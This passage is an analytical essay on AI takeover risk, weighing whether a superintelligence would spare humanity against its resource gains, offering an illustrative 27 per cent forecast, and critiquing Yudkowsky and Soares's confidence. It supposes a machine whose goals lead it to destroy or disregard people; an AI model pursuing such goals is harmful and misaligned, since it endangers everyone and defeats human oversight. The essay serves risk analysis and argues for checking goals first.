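How much a machine would have to care about people to spare them depends on what it would gain by harming them. If it could use the resources of a whole galaxy, it would give up only a tiny share by leaving the Earth alone, so even slight concern for people might be enough. Slight concern might not be enough if the machine saw people as a serious threat, or if it needed the Earth's resources before it could reach any others. A machine with no concern for people would not have this reason to spare them. Small differences in a machine's goal could therefore lead to completely different outcomes, and developers can't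 reliably check for those differences with present training methods.

A forecaster can keep the two parts of the prediction separate. Suppose that she gives a 30 per cent probability to a superintelligence having a goal that would lead it to destroy humanity if it could. If it has such a goal, she thinks it has a 90 per cent chance of succeeding. The probability of disaster by this route is then

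$$0.3 \times 0.9 = 0.27$$

or 27 per cent. These numbers are only an illustration. If she becomes certain that the machine would succeed, her forecast rises only to 30 per cent. The chess analogy supports the 90 per cent, because it concerns whether a superior agent gets what it wants. It can't support the 30 per cent, which has to come from evidence about the machine's goal.

People who expect a superintelligence to be harmless need such evidence too. They can't get it from the claim that the machine is unpredictable, because not knowing its goal gives no grounds for assuming that it will leave people alone. The forecast by Yudkowsky and Soares is coherent, but they are more confident in it than the arguments about convergent goals justify. Those arguments do point to a danger serious enough that a developer should have to show what a machine's goals are before giving it the chance to achieve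 them.
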